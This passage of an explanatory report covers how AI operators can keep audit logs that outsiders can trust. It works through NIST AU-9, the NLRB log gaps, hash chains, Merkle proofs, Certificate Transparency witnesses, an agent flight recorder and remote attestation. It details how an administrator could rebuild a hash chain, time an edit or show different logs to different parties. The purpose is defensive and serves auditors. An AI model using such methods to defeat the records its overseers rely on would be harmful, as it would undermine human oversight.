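On an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel workers, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second when it did not wait for records to be written to storage, and half of the requests took less than 0.14 milliseconds. When it did wait, it handled about 242 a second, and the typical delay rose to 16 milliseconds. Using eight workers left the rate about the same and doubled the delay to 32 milliseconds, because records have to be added one at a time to stay in order.

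A slowdown of more than a hundredfold would barely affect most AI products. The savings assistant's ten requests a second would use about 4% of that capacity, and 16 milliseconds is less than 1% of a two-second reply. Background writing makes more sense for a filter that screens 20,000 messages a second. Its operator could still wait for the records of the rare events that matter most, such as payments and administrator changes, to be stored before letting those events through.

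A record written before an action shows only that the system was about to act. The safest arrangement is to write one entry before the action and a linked entry with the result afterwards. If the result is missing, an investigator still knows which action to look up in the bank's or the mail server's records.

These figures come from one author, one computer and one simple policy, and Beshane reports that the released code for an earlier version did not reproduce the performance claimed for it. The size of the gap is still plausible because waiting for storage is slow on most computers. Writing first protects against crashes but not against an administrator with root access, who could replace the program, its keys and its log together. Beshane explicitly excludes such an administrator.

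### Unaltered records can still be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the system wrote them. It is complete if every event that should have an entry has one. If the savings administrator had switched logging off from 13:59 to 15:01, the remaining entries would all have been unaltered, but the log would have had no entries for the relevant hour.

Numbering the entries reveals some omissions. If entry 212 is missing from a run of 500, somebody deleted it or the system lost it, and Beshane's prototype will not restart when it finds such a gap. But an event that never received a number leaves no gap. If the savings operator's coding agent can reach the live servers without going through the gateway, the gateway's log will lack the agent's changes even though no numbers are missing. An operator that claims a complete log should say what the log covers, for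 instance "every request through the gateway", and list the routes around it.

An auditor can test a log's integrity from the log itself if the operator has protected it with hashes, but testing completeness requires comparing the log with something outside it. Signed receipts make this possible because a customer who holds one can demand the matching record, and an operator that cannot produce that record has lost or removed it. This works only for customers who received and kept receipts. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI has also called for giving users a ledger of what an agent did for them, which would serve the same purpose if users kept their own copies.

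Entries can also be false when they are first recorded. Beshane's prototype accepts the model's name, the user's identity and the time from whatever program calls it, and checks none of them. A valid signature on an entry that reads "version 4.2" shows only that the caller supplied those words, and a different model may have been running.

### Who writes the records and who keeps them

An AI agent should not write the only record of its own actions, because it can make mistakes and outsiders can manipulate it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model in an agent to a user of a shared computer, whose actions must all pass through software the user does not control. The equivalent software around the language model is the right place to record what the agent tried to do. The services the agent calls should keep their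 own records of what they carried out.

Because root access includes control over local logs, each entry should leave for another system as soon as it exists.

NIST's catalogue covers log protection in control AU-9, which STIGViewer and Open Security Architecture reproduce. The control has a basic requirement and seven optional enhancements. NIST also sorts its controls into baselines, which are starting sets for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high harm. The last column adds who could still bypass each measure.

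| Part of AU-9 | Requirement | Baselines | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and alert named staff if any occurs | All | Anyone the operator authorises |
| (1) | Write the audit trail to write-once media | None | Someone who stops the recording or destroys the media |
| (2) | Store records on a physically separate system | High | An administrator of both systems |
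| (3) | Use cryptography to protect the records' integrity | High | Whoever controls the keys |
| (4) | Let only a chosen group of privileged users manage logging | Moderate, high | A member of the group |
| (5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting chosen records | None | Two people acting together |
| (6) | Limit chosen privileged users to reading the records | None | Anyone outside that limit |
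| (7) | Store records under a different operating system | None | An administrator of both systems |

An operator can meet the moderate baseline while keeping its logs on the same machine as the AI system, and can meet the high baseline without write-once storage. An auditor can therefore learn little from a statement that a company "complies with AU-9" without knowing which enhancements the company uses.

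The savings operator could make a cheap improvement by sending the records to a separate cloud account that only its internal audit staff can administer. The platform engineer could still stop new records but could no longer delete old ones. The operator would have to trust the audit staff and the cloud provider. An executive with authority over both teams could still order a deletion.

With write-once storage, even the audit staff can't delete records. NIST's guidance, reproduced by myctrl.tools, counts recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs as write-once, but excludes USB drives and tapes with a write-protect switch, because someone can flip the switch back. Many cloud providers sell storage that blocks deletions until a set date. The block relies on the provider's software, so the customer must trust the provider. The customer should also ask what happens to the records if someone closes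 the account.

An outside custodian, such as an audit firm that receives a copy of each entry within seconds, offers the most protection against the operator's management, because management cannot recall entries it has already sent. Management can still withhold new entries. To help detect this, the logging program can send a short "still running" message every minute, and the custodian can raise an alarm when the messages stop. In the savings example, about 62 of these messages would have failed to arrive. An administrator who kept the messages going and suppressed only the log entries for prompt edits would get past this check, although the prompt hashes in the request entries would still have changed.

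### Missing logs at the National Labor Relations Board

Daniel Berulis helped run the cloud systems of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a US agency that handles disputes over unions and unfair labour practices. In April 2025, he made a sworn statement to Congress about the agency and staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative. The statement appears in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

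According to Berulis, DOGE staff arrived around 3 March, and his team had to give them "tenant owner" accounts, the highest level of access to the agency's Microsoft cloud. Someone with such an account can hide logs, send them elsewhere and sometimes delete them. Berulis could use his own strongest role for at most an hour at a time, and he needed approval and a stated reason each time. The agency also had limited roles designed for auditors. He says he heard second-hand, from an assistant chief information officer, of an instruction to keep no records of the new accounts.

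Over the next few days, Berulis found a network monitor switched off, a stretch of missing records, and signs that about 10 gigabytes of data had left the network. He believes an insider copied data and hid the evidence. But he also describes monitoring tools that were missing or badly configured, and shared administrator accounts that nobody reviewed, so some of the missing records may never have been created. He wrote that the gaps made it impossible to prove exactly what data had left.

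The NLRB disputed his account. Its spokesman, Tim Bearese, said DOGE had neither requested nor received access and that an internal investigation had found no breach, according to MPR News' *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025).

A year later, *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found no sign-ins by two DOGE team members between 16 April and 25 July 2025. The finding does not cover early March, which GAO left to the NLRB's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the inspector general had opened an inquiry by May 2025. The inquiry was still open in July 2026, according to a WIRED article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

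GAO also ran into missing records. The NLRB had given the two team members accounts on two personnel systems and deleted those accounts in August 2025, as is routine when people leave. GAO had started its audit in April but had not yet asked to observe the systems, so it could no longer verify what the accounts had allowed. WIRED concluded that the records of what DOGE staff had accessed were gone, which goes further than GAO's report. GAO still had the sign-in logs for the main accounts that the two would have needed to reach any system.

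The inspector general may learn more from records that the NLRB's cloud administrators could not alter. Microsoft may have its own record of when accounts appeared. The building's visitor records could also help, because NLRB officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, while Berulis says building security let DOGE staff in six weeks earlier.

### Matching the records against a supplier's bill

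Berulis also found that the agency's cloud bill had grown by 8% in a month but listed no new resources. He suspected that somebody had created something expensive and quickly removed it, or had upgraded existing resources without approval. Ordinary growth in use could also raise the bill, so the increase was a reason to investigate but did not prove either suspicion. Checking the bill is still useful because an administrator who can delete a server and its logs usually cannot delete the supplier's charge for it.

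Operators can do this deliberately every month. Suppose a cloud supplier bills the savings operator for 10,000 processor-hours (a processor-hour is one processor running for one hour), and the logs account for 9,700. The other 300 could have been used for harmless overhead or for running a model that appears in no log. An auditor can narrow the gap as follows.

1. Get the bill and the hourly usage data directly from the supplier, since a copy from the operator could be incomplete.
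2. Match every job in the logs to a billed machine and hour. This produces the figure of 9,700.
3. List innocent explanations, and test each against a source that the operator's administrators do not control. The supplier's records show 1,500 machine starts, each with six minutes of billed time before the logging program was ready, which makes 150 hours. They also show two machines that sat idle for 45 hours each, or 90 hours.
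4. Subtract these from the gap. That leaves 60 hours.

The platform engineer says the 60 hours were tests and produces a test log. The log does not prove this, because the person who could most easily run an unlogged model could also write a false log. An invoice from an outside testing firm that worked on those dates would be better evidence.

Sixty hours is only 0.6% of the bill, but it is 216,000 seconds, enough for 72,000 replies if each takes three seconds of processor time. The pattern matters as much as the total. If the hours are spread thinly over the month, they probably come from overhead that nobody thought to list, but if they fall in one weekend under one account, they look like a computing job that someone ran.

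A perfect match would not prove that the operator was honest either. Editing a system prompt uses almost no processor time, so the bill would have looked normal in the month when the administrator changed the prompt. A dishonest operator could also invent jobs to fill any gap between its records and the bill. An operator that owns its computers receives no such bill, although an electricity meter can serve as a rougher check.

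The auditor should therefore check that the partner bank's list of new accounts matches the assistant's entries for accounts it opened. If the operator rents its model, the auditor should also check that the supplier's count of requests matches the gateway's.

### Privacy, retention and cost

A log complete enough for an auditor to reconstruct everything also contains everything customers told the assistant. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs become targets for attack because they may hold users' messages and sensitive details of tool calls.

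The operator can reduce the conflict by splitting the record. It keeps settings, approvals and hashes for years, but stores the text of conversations separately, lets fewer people read it, and deletes it after some weeks. Nobody can then recover the text from its hash, but a customer who kept a copy can show that the copy matches the hash.

Beshane warns that hashing does not conceal short or predictable text. Someone who has the hash of a customer's four-digit code can hash all 10,000 possibilities in under a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each text before hashing prevents this, provided the operator deletes the number along with the text. The customer's receipt must then include the number so that the customer can still prove a match.

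Logs have to be kept for longer than it takes someone to notice a problem. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). A log kept for 30 days would have lost the first 12 of those days by the time anyone looked. An auditor who visits once a year would have logs for only about a twelfth of the year. Routine deletion should also stop on the day an audit or inquiry begins, before the auditor asks for any particular record. If the NLRB had done that, GAO could have checked what powers the two accounts had.

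For a product that handles text, the cost of storage is a weak reason to keep records only briefly, though operators often cite cost. At ten requests a second and 20 kilobytes for each full entry, the savings assistant produces about 6.3 terabytes of records a year. At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's records would cost around $126 a month. Storing images and video would cost far more, and so would the staff to review the logs and handle customers' deletion requests.

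Detailed logging can also slow a system down. *ADR 0001 logging management NIST controls*, an internal design note from the drone company DroneUp, includes NIST guidance that an organisation may want the ability to log every file access but turn it on only in specific circumstances. Whoever controls that setting also controls what the auditor will later see, so the outside custodian should receive a record of every change to the logging level, including who made it and why.

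## Making later changes to the records detectable

Some operators will not send every log entry to an outside custodian, because of the cost or because the entries contain customers' messages. They can still keep a tamper-evident log, which lets anyone who checks it detect a changed or deleted entry. Few AI systems have one. According to Pirch and colleagues, most AI agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

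### Chaining the entries

A hash stored next to a log entry gives little protection, since anyone who can rewrite the entry can also replace the hash. A hash chain makes the entries depend on one another. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the program then hashes the whole entry, including that earlier hash. The savings operator's change log might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

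| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 March, 09:12: input filter updated | 0000 | 3f1a |
| 2 | 12 March, 14:00: fee instruction removed from prompt | 3f1a | b802 |
| 3 | 12 March, 15:00: fee instruction restored | b802 | 77c4 |
| 4 | 13 March, 10:30: new tool connected | 77c4 | e95d |
| 5 | 14 March, 16:45: log storage enlarged | e95d | 1c60 |

If the administrator deletes entries 2 and 3, entry 4 still contains 77c4, which no longer matches the hash of the entry before it. Changing one word of entry 2 would change its hash, which would no longer match the b802 in entry 3. Only the last entry can be changed or deleted without causing a mismatch, because no later entry contains its hash.

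An administrator who controls the whole chain can repair it, though. After deleting entries 2 and 3, the administrator writes 3f1a into entry 4, computes a new hash for entry 4, copies that hash into entry 5, and repeats the process to the end of the chain. The result is a valid chain with two entries missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents whose prototype took about 48 millionths of a second to write and chain an entry. At that speed, an administrator could rebuild a week of the savings assistant's request log, about six million entries, in five minutes. Signing the entries doesn't help if the key is on the same server, because an administrator with root access can get the key too.

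A chain kept only on the operator's own server is therefore good at revealing damaged files, lost records and clumsy edits, but it offers almost no protection against the operator or a skilled insider with root access.

### Destroying old keys

In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a property called forward integrity: someone who takes over a computer today should be unable to alter yesterday's entries without detection. A simple version works like this:

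1. The auditor creates a secret key, K1, installs it on the server and keeps a copy elsewhere.
2. For an hour, the server uses K1 to compute a seal for each entry. The seal is a short code that depends on both the entry and the key, so nobody without the key can produce it.
3. At the end of the hour, the server hashes K1 to make K2, then erases K1.
4. It seals the next hour's entries with K2, hashes K2 to make K3, and so on.

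The auditor can recompute every key from K1 and check every seal. An intruder who breaks in during hour 50 finds only K50. Since nobody can feasibly run a hash backwards, the intruder cannot recover K49 or reseal an altered entry from an earlier hour. The method in Schneier and Kelsey (1999), *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, also encrypts the earlier entries, so the intruder cannot read them.

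But the intruder can hash K50 to get K51 and every later key, and so can forge anything written after the break-in. An insider with temporary access can do the same. A platform engineer at the savings operator who copied the current key during an approved hour of root access in February could reseal any entry from March. The auditor should install a new key after each such session, although that fails if the engineer left behind a program to copy it.

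Forward integrity assumes that the server was honest at the start. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) argue that it is more realistic to distrust the log's operator from the beginning. An operator can keep the key K1 instead of erasing it, and an outsider can't easily tell.

### Sending the latest hash out of reach

A better defence against the operator is to send the chain's latest hash, at regular intervals, to somebody the operator's administrators cannot influence. The savings operator could use its partner bank or its audit firm. The recipient needs to store only 32 bytes each time and learns nothing about customers. If an administrator later rebuilds the chain, its hash will differ from the one the recipient holds.

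An entry is protected only once the operator has sent the bank a hash that covers it. If the operator sends a hash every ten minutes, the one the bank receives at 14:10 covers the entry from 14:00. Until then, the administrator can still delete the entry and rebuild the chain.

An administrator who plans an edit in advance can make it within that gap, but one who decides to alter the record a week later, after a customer complains, cannot hide the change because the hash has already been sent. This is probably the main benefit of sending hashes out, since most people who alter records presumably do so once they know what an investigator will look for. An operator that wants an undetected false record has to falsify it at the time, before it knows which events will matter.

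However, a mismatch does not show what the original entry contained, or whether the log changed because someone altered it on purpose or because a disk failed. Answering those questions requires a surviving copy, so custody of the full records still matters.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

Suppose a customer asks the operator to prove that the log contains the entry for one request. With a hash chain, the customer needs every later entry to connect that request to the hash held by the bank, which exposes other people's records. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one event in a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes. Their prototype used a Merkle tree and did it in 3 kilobytes.

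A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, it looks like this:

```
                    root
               /            \
          h1-4                h5-8
         /    \              /    \
     h1-2      h3-4      h5-6      h7-8
     /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
    h1  h2    h3  h4    h5  h6    h7  h8
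```

Here h6 is the hash of entry 6, h5-6 is the hash of h5 and h6 joined together, and h5-8 is the hash of h5-6 and h7-8 joined together. The root depends on all eight entries.

To prove that entry 6 is in the log, the operator gives the customer the entry and three hashes: h5, h7-8 and h1-4. The customer already has the root from the bank, and does the following:

1. Hash entry 6 to get h6.
2. Join h5 and h6, and hash them to get h5-6.
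3. Join h5-6 and h7-8, and hash them to get h5-8.
4. Join h1-4 and h5-8, and hash them to get the root.

If the result matches the bank's copy, entry 6 is in the log that the root describes, and the customer has confirmed this without seeing any other entry. To pass off a different entry 6, an operator would have to find other data that produce the same hashes, which nobody knows how to do with a modern hash function.

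The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. Eight entries need three hashes, because 2³ = 8. A log of about one billion entries, which the savings assistant would take more than three years to produce, needs 30, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, the 30 hashes take up 960 bytes.

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies a public logging system for website certificates, defines the hash tree for any number of entries. It also adds one marker to the front of each entry and a different marker to the front of each pair of hashes before they are hashed. Without these markers, someone could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

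### Proving that a later log extends an earlier one

The bank might hold one root from noon and another from one o'clock, and want to check that the later log contains all the earlier entries, unchanged and in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

Suppose the log had six entries at noon and eight at one o'clock. The noon root was the hash of h1-4 and h5-6. The operator sends the bank the hashes h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The bank joins and hashes the first two, and checks that the result is the noon root. It then hashes h5-6 with h7-8 to get h5-8, hashes h1-4 with h5-8, and checks that this gives the one o'clock root.

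Both calculations used the same h1-4 and h5-6, so both logs must have the same first six entries. If an administrator had changed entry 3 at half past twelve, the new tree would have a different h1-4, and no single value of h1-4 would produce both roots.

This is called a consistency proof, and it also stays small. *RFC 9162* puts the maximum at one hash more than the number of levels, so a billion-entry log needs at most 31 hashes. The bank could check the savings operator's log every minute for a day by downloading about 1.4 megabytes in total.

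Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to label the tree so that the operator can delete old entries and still prove that it deleted nothing it should have kept. This would suit an operator that must erase customers' messages after a few weeks but keep records of its administrators' actions for years. In 2009, their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for most AI products.

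### Certificate Transparency

The web has used public logs of this kind for years. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain cryptographic key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these statements, and browsers trust hundreds of them. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates, which would have let them impersonate other people's sites. That attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, which works as follows:

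1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits its contents to several public logs run by other organisations.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate. Major browsers refuse a certificate that lacks timestamps from at least two logs.
4. Organisations called monitors download the new entries, check that each log has only grown, and tell website owners about certificates in their names.

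Certificate Transparency logs make it hard for a certificate authority to issue a false certificate secretly, though they don't prevent it from issuing one. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) cites the case against the authority Symantec, in which the logs revealed several rogue certificates.

Public logs help only if somebody checks them, however. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. Fina said they were for internal testing, and there is no evidence that anyone misused them. Cloudflare runs a public log and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but although these certificates were in the public logs all along, it did not notice them until other people pointed them out in September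 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company's alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. The system also produced so many other alerts that staff had not switched it on for all of the company's own domains. Staff then misjudged the first two reports about the certificates.

An AI operator that publishes a root every minute could have the same problem. If neither the bank nor the auditor ever asks for a proof, the operator can rewrite its history as freely as if it had published no roots. Crosby and Wallach also say that a log is not tamper-evident at all if its operator knows which entries nobody will check.

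### Entries that never reach the log

The operator of a certificate log can also break its promise by signing a timestamp for a certificate and never adding the certificate to the log. Treitz and Künnemann used a program that searches for attacks on security protocols to work out which parties Certificate Transparency can identify as responsible when something goes wrong. They found that a dishonest authority and log operator can work together to get a browser to accept a false certificate that an honest monitor never sees. The basic system can therefore identify a guilty authority only if the log operators are honest.

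Browsers could catch this by requesting an inclusion proof from the log each time, but none of those examined does so. The request would slow down the connection and reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. As a partial remedy, some users' Chrome browsers send a random sample of the certificates they encounter to a checking service that Google runs. If each false certificate has a probability *p* of being checked, and an attacker uses *n* of them, the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

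The same formula applies to an AI operator that gives its customers signed receipts. Suppose one customer in a hundred keeps the receipt and later asks for an inclusion proof. An operator that left out 300 customers' entries would have about a 95% chance of being caught. If it left out only one customer's, the chance would be 1%. Receipts therefore protect much better against widespread omissions than against an operator hiding how it treated one person.

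### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs. The savings operator might give its regulator the root of a log that includes the two prompt edits and show the auditor a log without them. The operator only adds entries to each log, so each passes every inclusion and consistency proof. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms in their specification cannot detect this, and that users therefore have to trust each log's operator.

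The regulator and the auditor would discover the trick as soon as they compared roots for the same number of entries. If the operator signed both roots, the regulator and auditor would also have proof. Getting people to compare roots is difficult, partly because browsers, for instance, have no standard way to communicate with each other. *Fortress* (2026) explores using people's existing connections, such as the contact lists in a messaging app. *VCT* (2026), a system for recording conversations with language models, compares the roots held by a single user's devices. This protects that user's conversations without publishing them, but it would not reveal a hidden change to a system prompt, which users never see.

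Treitz and Künnemann found that comparing roots can expose a log operator that shows people different versions of the log, but does not always reveal what was missing or who else was involved, because a root does not contain the entries.

A more practical solution is to appoint witnesses, independent organisations that each sign a log's new root only after using a consistency proof to check that it extends the last root they signed. The auditor then accepts only roots signed by enough witnesses. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to establish that a log only grows, but several are needed to establish that everyone sees the same log.

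The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses the operator would have to corrupt. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and the auditor requires ten signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses never do that, so the operator would need at least five dishonest ones. If the auditor required only seven signatures, the operator could show one log to seven honest witnesses and another to a different seven. Requiring all 15 would be safest, but a single broken witness would then stop the auditor from accepting any new root. The regulator and the auditor also have to use the same list of witnesses, because otherwise the operator could show a different log to each list.

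Witnesses also have to be independent of each other. transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 small witness devices, built so that others can inspect their hardware and software. But the devices all come from one team at Google, TrustFabric, and the site says the network needs more organisations. The savings operator might do better to use the bank, the audit firm and the regulator as witnesses than to rely on 15 copies of the same device.

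An AI operator that logs its own system needs witnesses more than a certificate authority does, because it both produces the entries and runs the log. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who develops transparency logs, notes that in Certificate Transparency, different companies do these two jobs. In newer systems, one organisation usually does both, so these systems include stronger protection against showing different people different logs.

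### The Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder combines these methods in a log for AI agents. For each action, it records eight things:

- what the model proposed to do
- which rules the system checked
- which person approved the action
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the documents and tool results the agent had used
- the versions of the software
- any other agent that had delegated the task.

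It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model suppliers may forbid customers to log it.

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch of, say, 100. It hashes each tree's root together with the previous batch's result, so a missing batch can be detected. It then places the combined hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and the operator cannot rewrite. The operator keeps the contents of the entries, encrypted under separate keys, so it can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

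Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten different places. The table gives the share of attempts that each version detected:

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With hashes on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
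| Create a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the final entry. The last row matters most to an outsider because it is closest to the case where an administrator rebuilds the log. Nothing kept on the operator's own machine detected a second version, since each version was internally consistent. The 100% detection rate for Merkle trees in the first three rows also appears to depend on the attacker not changing the stored hashes, and a capable administrator would change them.

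The full system typically took 48 millionths of a second to record an entry, compared with 20 for a plain log, and each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272. About one entry in a hundred took much longer, around 30 thousandths of a second, because the recorder was preparing a hash for the blockchain, but most users wouldn't notice a delay that short.

The cost of publishing a hash depends on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that recording 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The savings assistant would publish a hash every ten seconds, which at the same rates would cost about $20 a day on the cheaper network or $59,000 a day on Ethereum. Publishing once a minute on the cheaper network would cost about $1,200 a year.

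Many operators don't need a blockchain. The paper says that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper where both sides have already agreed on an auditor. A blockchain is most useful when two companies have a dispute and haven't agreed in advance on anyone to trust. Even then, they need to have established which blockchain account belongs to the operator, or the operator could keep a second log under another name.

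All of these results come from the system's own developers. They wrote the attacks, ran each detection test once, and used artificial data for most of the work. They did measure the recorder's speed on five real coding-agent tasks, but those contained only 38 events. They measured the blockchain fees with 100 transactions on a test network. They did not compare the system with other tamper-evident logs, and no outside investigator has used it on a real incident. The basic methods are old and well studied, so the detection results are believable. The software is a prototype of about 1,500 lines, so there is less reason to be confident in it.

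### False entries and missing events

An inclusion proof shows that an entry has not changed since the operator committed to it by sending out a root, but the entry may have been false from the start. If the savings assistant's gateway recorded the approved prompt's hash but sent the model a different prompt, every witness would still sign the root, because witnesses never check the entries' contents.

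The proofs cannot reveal missing events either, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness was not one of their aims. If an administrator switches logging off for an hour, the chain links the last entry before the gap to the first one after it, and every proof still works.

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that users often carry out only some of the checks and then believe they have verified the log. An auditor who receives a valid proof from an operator should therefore ask which program wrote the entry, who could change that program, and what outside evidence supports the entry's contents.

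*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own records with those on an aircraft. The manufacturer seals the flight data recorder and an independent investigator opens it, but the crew write the logbook, so even a careful, tamper-evident logbook is only as trustworthy as they are. By that comparison, the Agent Flight Recorder is a logbook, because the operator runs the software that writes it. Its developers suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it has loaded, so that an outsider could check whether the operator had altered the gateway, but they have not built this.

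## Checking which model and software are running

Some processors can prove to an outsider which program a computer has loaded. The technique, called remote attestation, produces a statement signed with a key inside the chip, where the computer's administrators cannot copy it. The statement can support a log entry such as "version 4.2". Without it, anyone reading the log has to trust the program that wrote the entry. The most demanding outside audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would call for remote attestation.

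Ordinary servers offer nothing similar. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential AI services, points out that an operator who controls both a server's hardware and its software can read everything the server processes. The same control would let the operator swap the model or the prompt without being detected.

Attestation normally relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including administrators' tools. Early versions had little memory and needed specially written software. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer), so developers can use ordinary programs.

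### From power-on to the first message

Suppose the savings operator runs its assistant in a protected virtual machine, and the customer's app has to check that machine before sending it anything. The steps below slightly simplify the sequence in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which covers WhatsApp's AI features.

1. At the factory, the chip maker puts a unique secret into each processor and certifies the signing key that comes from it.
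2. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the first software it loads. That software checks the hash of the next part before loading it, and so on up to the program that runs the model. Together these hashes form the measurement.
3. The customer's app sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
4. The protected machine creates a new pair of encryption keys. The processor then signs a report that covers the measurement, the nonce and the public key of the pair.
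5. The app checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the nonce is its own and that the processor has recent security patches. It also compares the measurement with a public list of versions and rejects any that the operator has withdrawn.
6. If every check passes, the app uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the customer's message. Only the measured software holds the matching private key.

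Without the nonce, an old report would keep working indefinitely. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes this flaw in an early version of the WhatsApp system, which the security firm audited before launch. An attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have kept its report and keys and used them to run a fake server anywhere.

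If the savings operator had included its system prompt in the measurement, removing the fee instruction at 14:00 would have produced a measurement that was not on the public list, and customers' apps would have refused to connect. The administrator could have switched the machine off, but could not have made the processor sign the old measurement for the new prompt. If the program had instead read the prompt from an unmeasured file, removing the instruction would not have changed the measurement. An auditor who receives a valid attestation should therefore check which layers of the system it covers.

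### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The original servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced version of its phone and computer operating systems.

Staff repairing an outage on a conventional service can often log in with very broad powers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that limits on those powers are exceptionally difficult to enforce while someone is using them, so Apple left out the tools that provide that access. The servers have no remote shell (a way of typing commands on a distant machine), no interactive debugging and no general-purpose logging. Only log entries and measurements of types that Apple specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and nobody can add code while the server is running.

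The platform engineer would have almost no administrator powers over a running machine. The power to change the service would belong to the people who can sign a new release.

Apple also publishes the measurement of every production version in an append-only log, and a customer's device sends requests only to servers whose measurements appear there. If the device works as Apple describes, a version missing from the log would receive no customer data. Apple publishes the software too, but may do so up to 90 days after the log entry, so a harmful version could run for nearly three months before outsiders could examine it. They would at least know that the version existed, because Apple cannot remove the entry without detection.

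Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how anyone with a suitable Mac can download the programs in these releases, check that the log is consistent, start a release in a virtual machine, send requests to a demonstration model, and modify the software to look for weaknesses. Apple also publishes the source code of some components under a limited-use licence, including the part that builds and checks attestations and the part that filters logs. It offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks.

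The service is also designed so that Apple cannot tell who sent a request. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without revealing whose it is. Apple did this to stop an attacker from steering one person's requests to a compromised server. The same measures would make it harder for any operator to give auditors a better-behaved version than customers get. Most tests that use an auditor's own account are vulnerable to that kind of substitution.

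These protections work well against mistakes and against a single dishonest employee. They offer weaker assurance against deception by Apple itself, because Apple designs the original system's chips, writes its software and supplies the devices that check the measurements. The company would still have to hide any deception from researchers who inspect the system and could earn a lot of money by exposing it.

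Apple began to spread that control more widely in June 2026, when it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google's cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Attestation for components that could leak user data if compromised now depends on at least two independent chip vendors. Apple also keeps a verifiable list of all the Google hardware in the service, and still decides which software its devices will trust. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

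Much of this was unfinished when Apple announced it. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period, and InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. An assessor should check which protections were active on the date in question.

Private Cloud Compute's servers protect privacy by deleting each request after answering it, so nobody can later look up what the system told a particular customer unless the customer kept the reply. An operator such as the savings company, which needs records of advice and payments, would have to put its logging program inside the measured software. An outsider could then verify that the program sends each entry to the custodian.

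### Designs from Meta, Google and Anthropic

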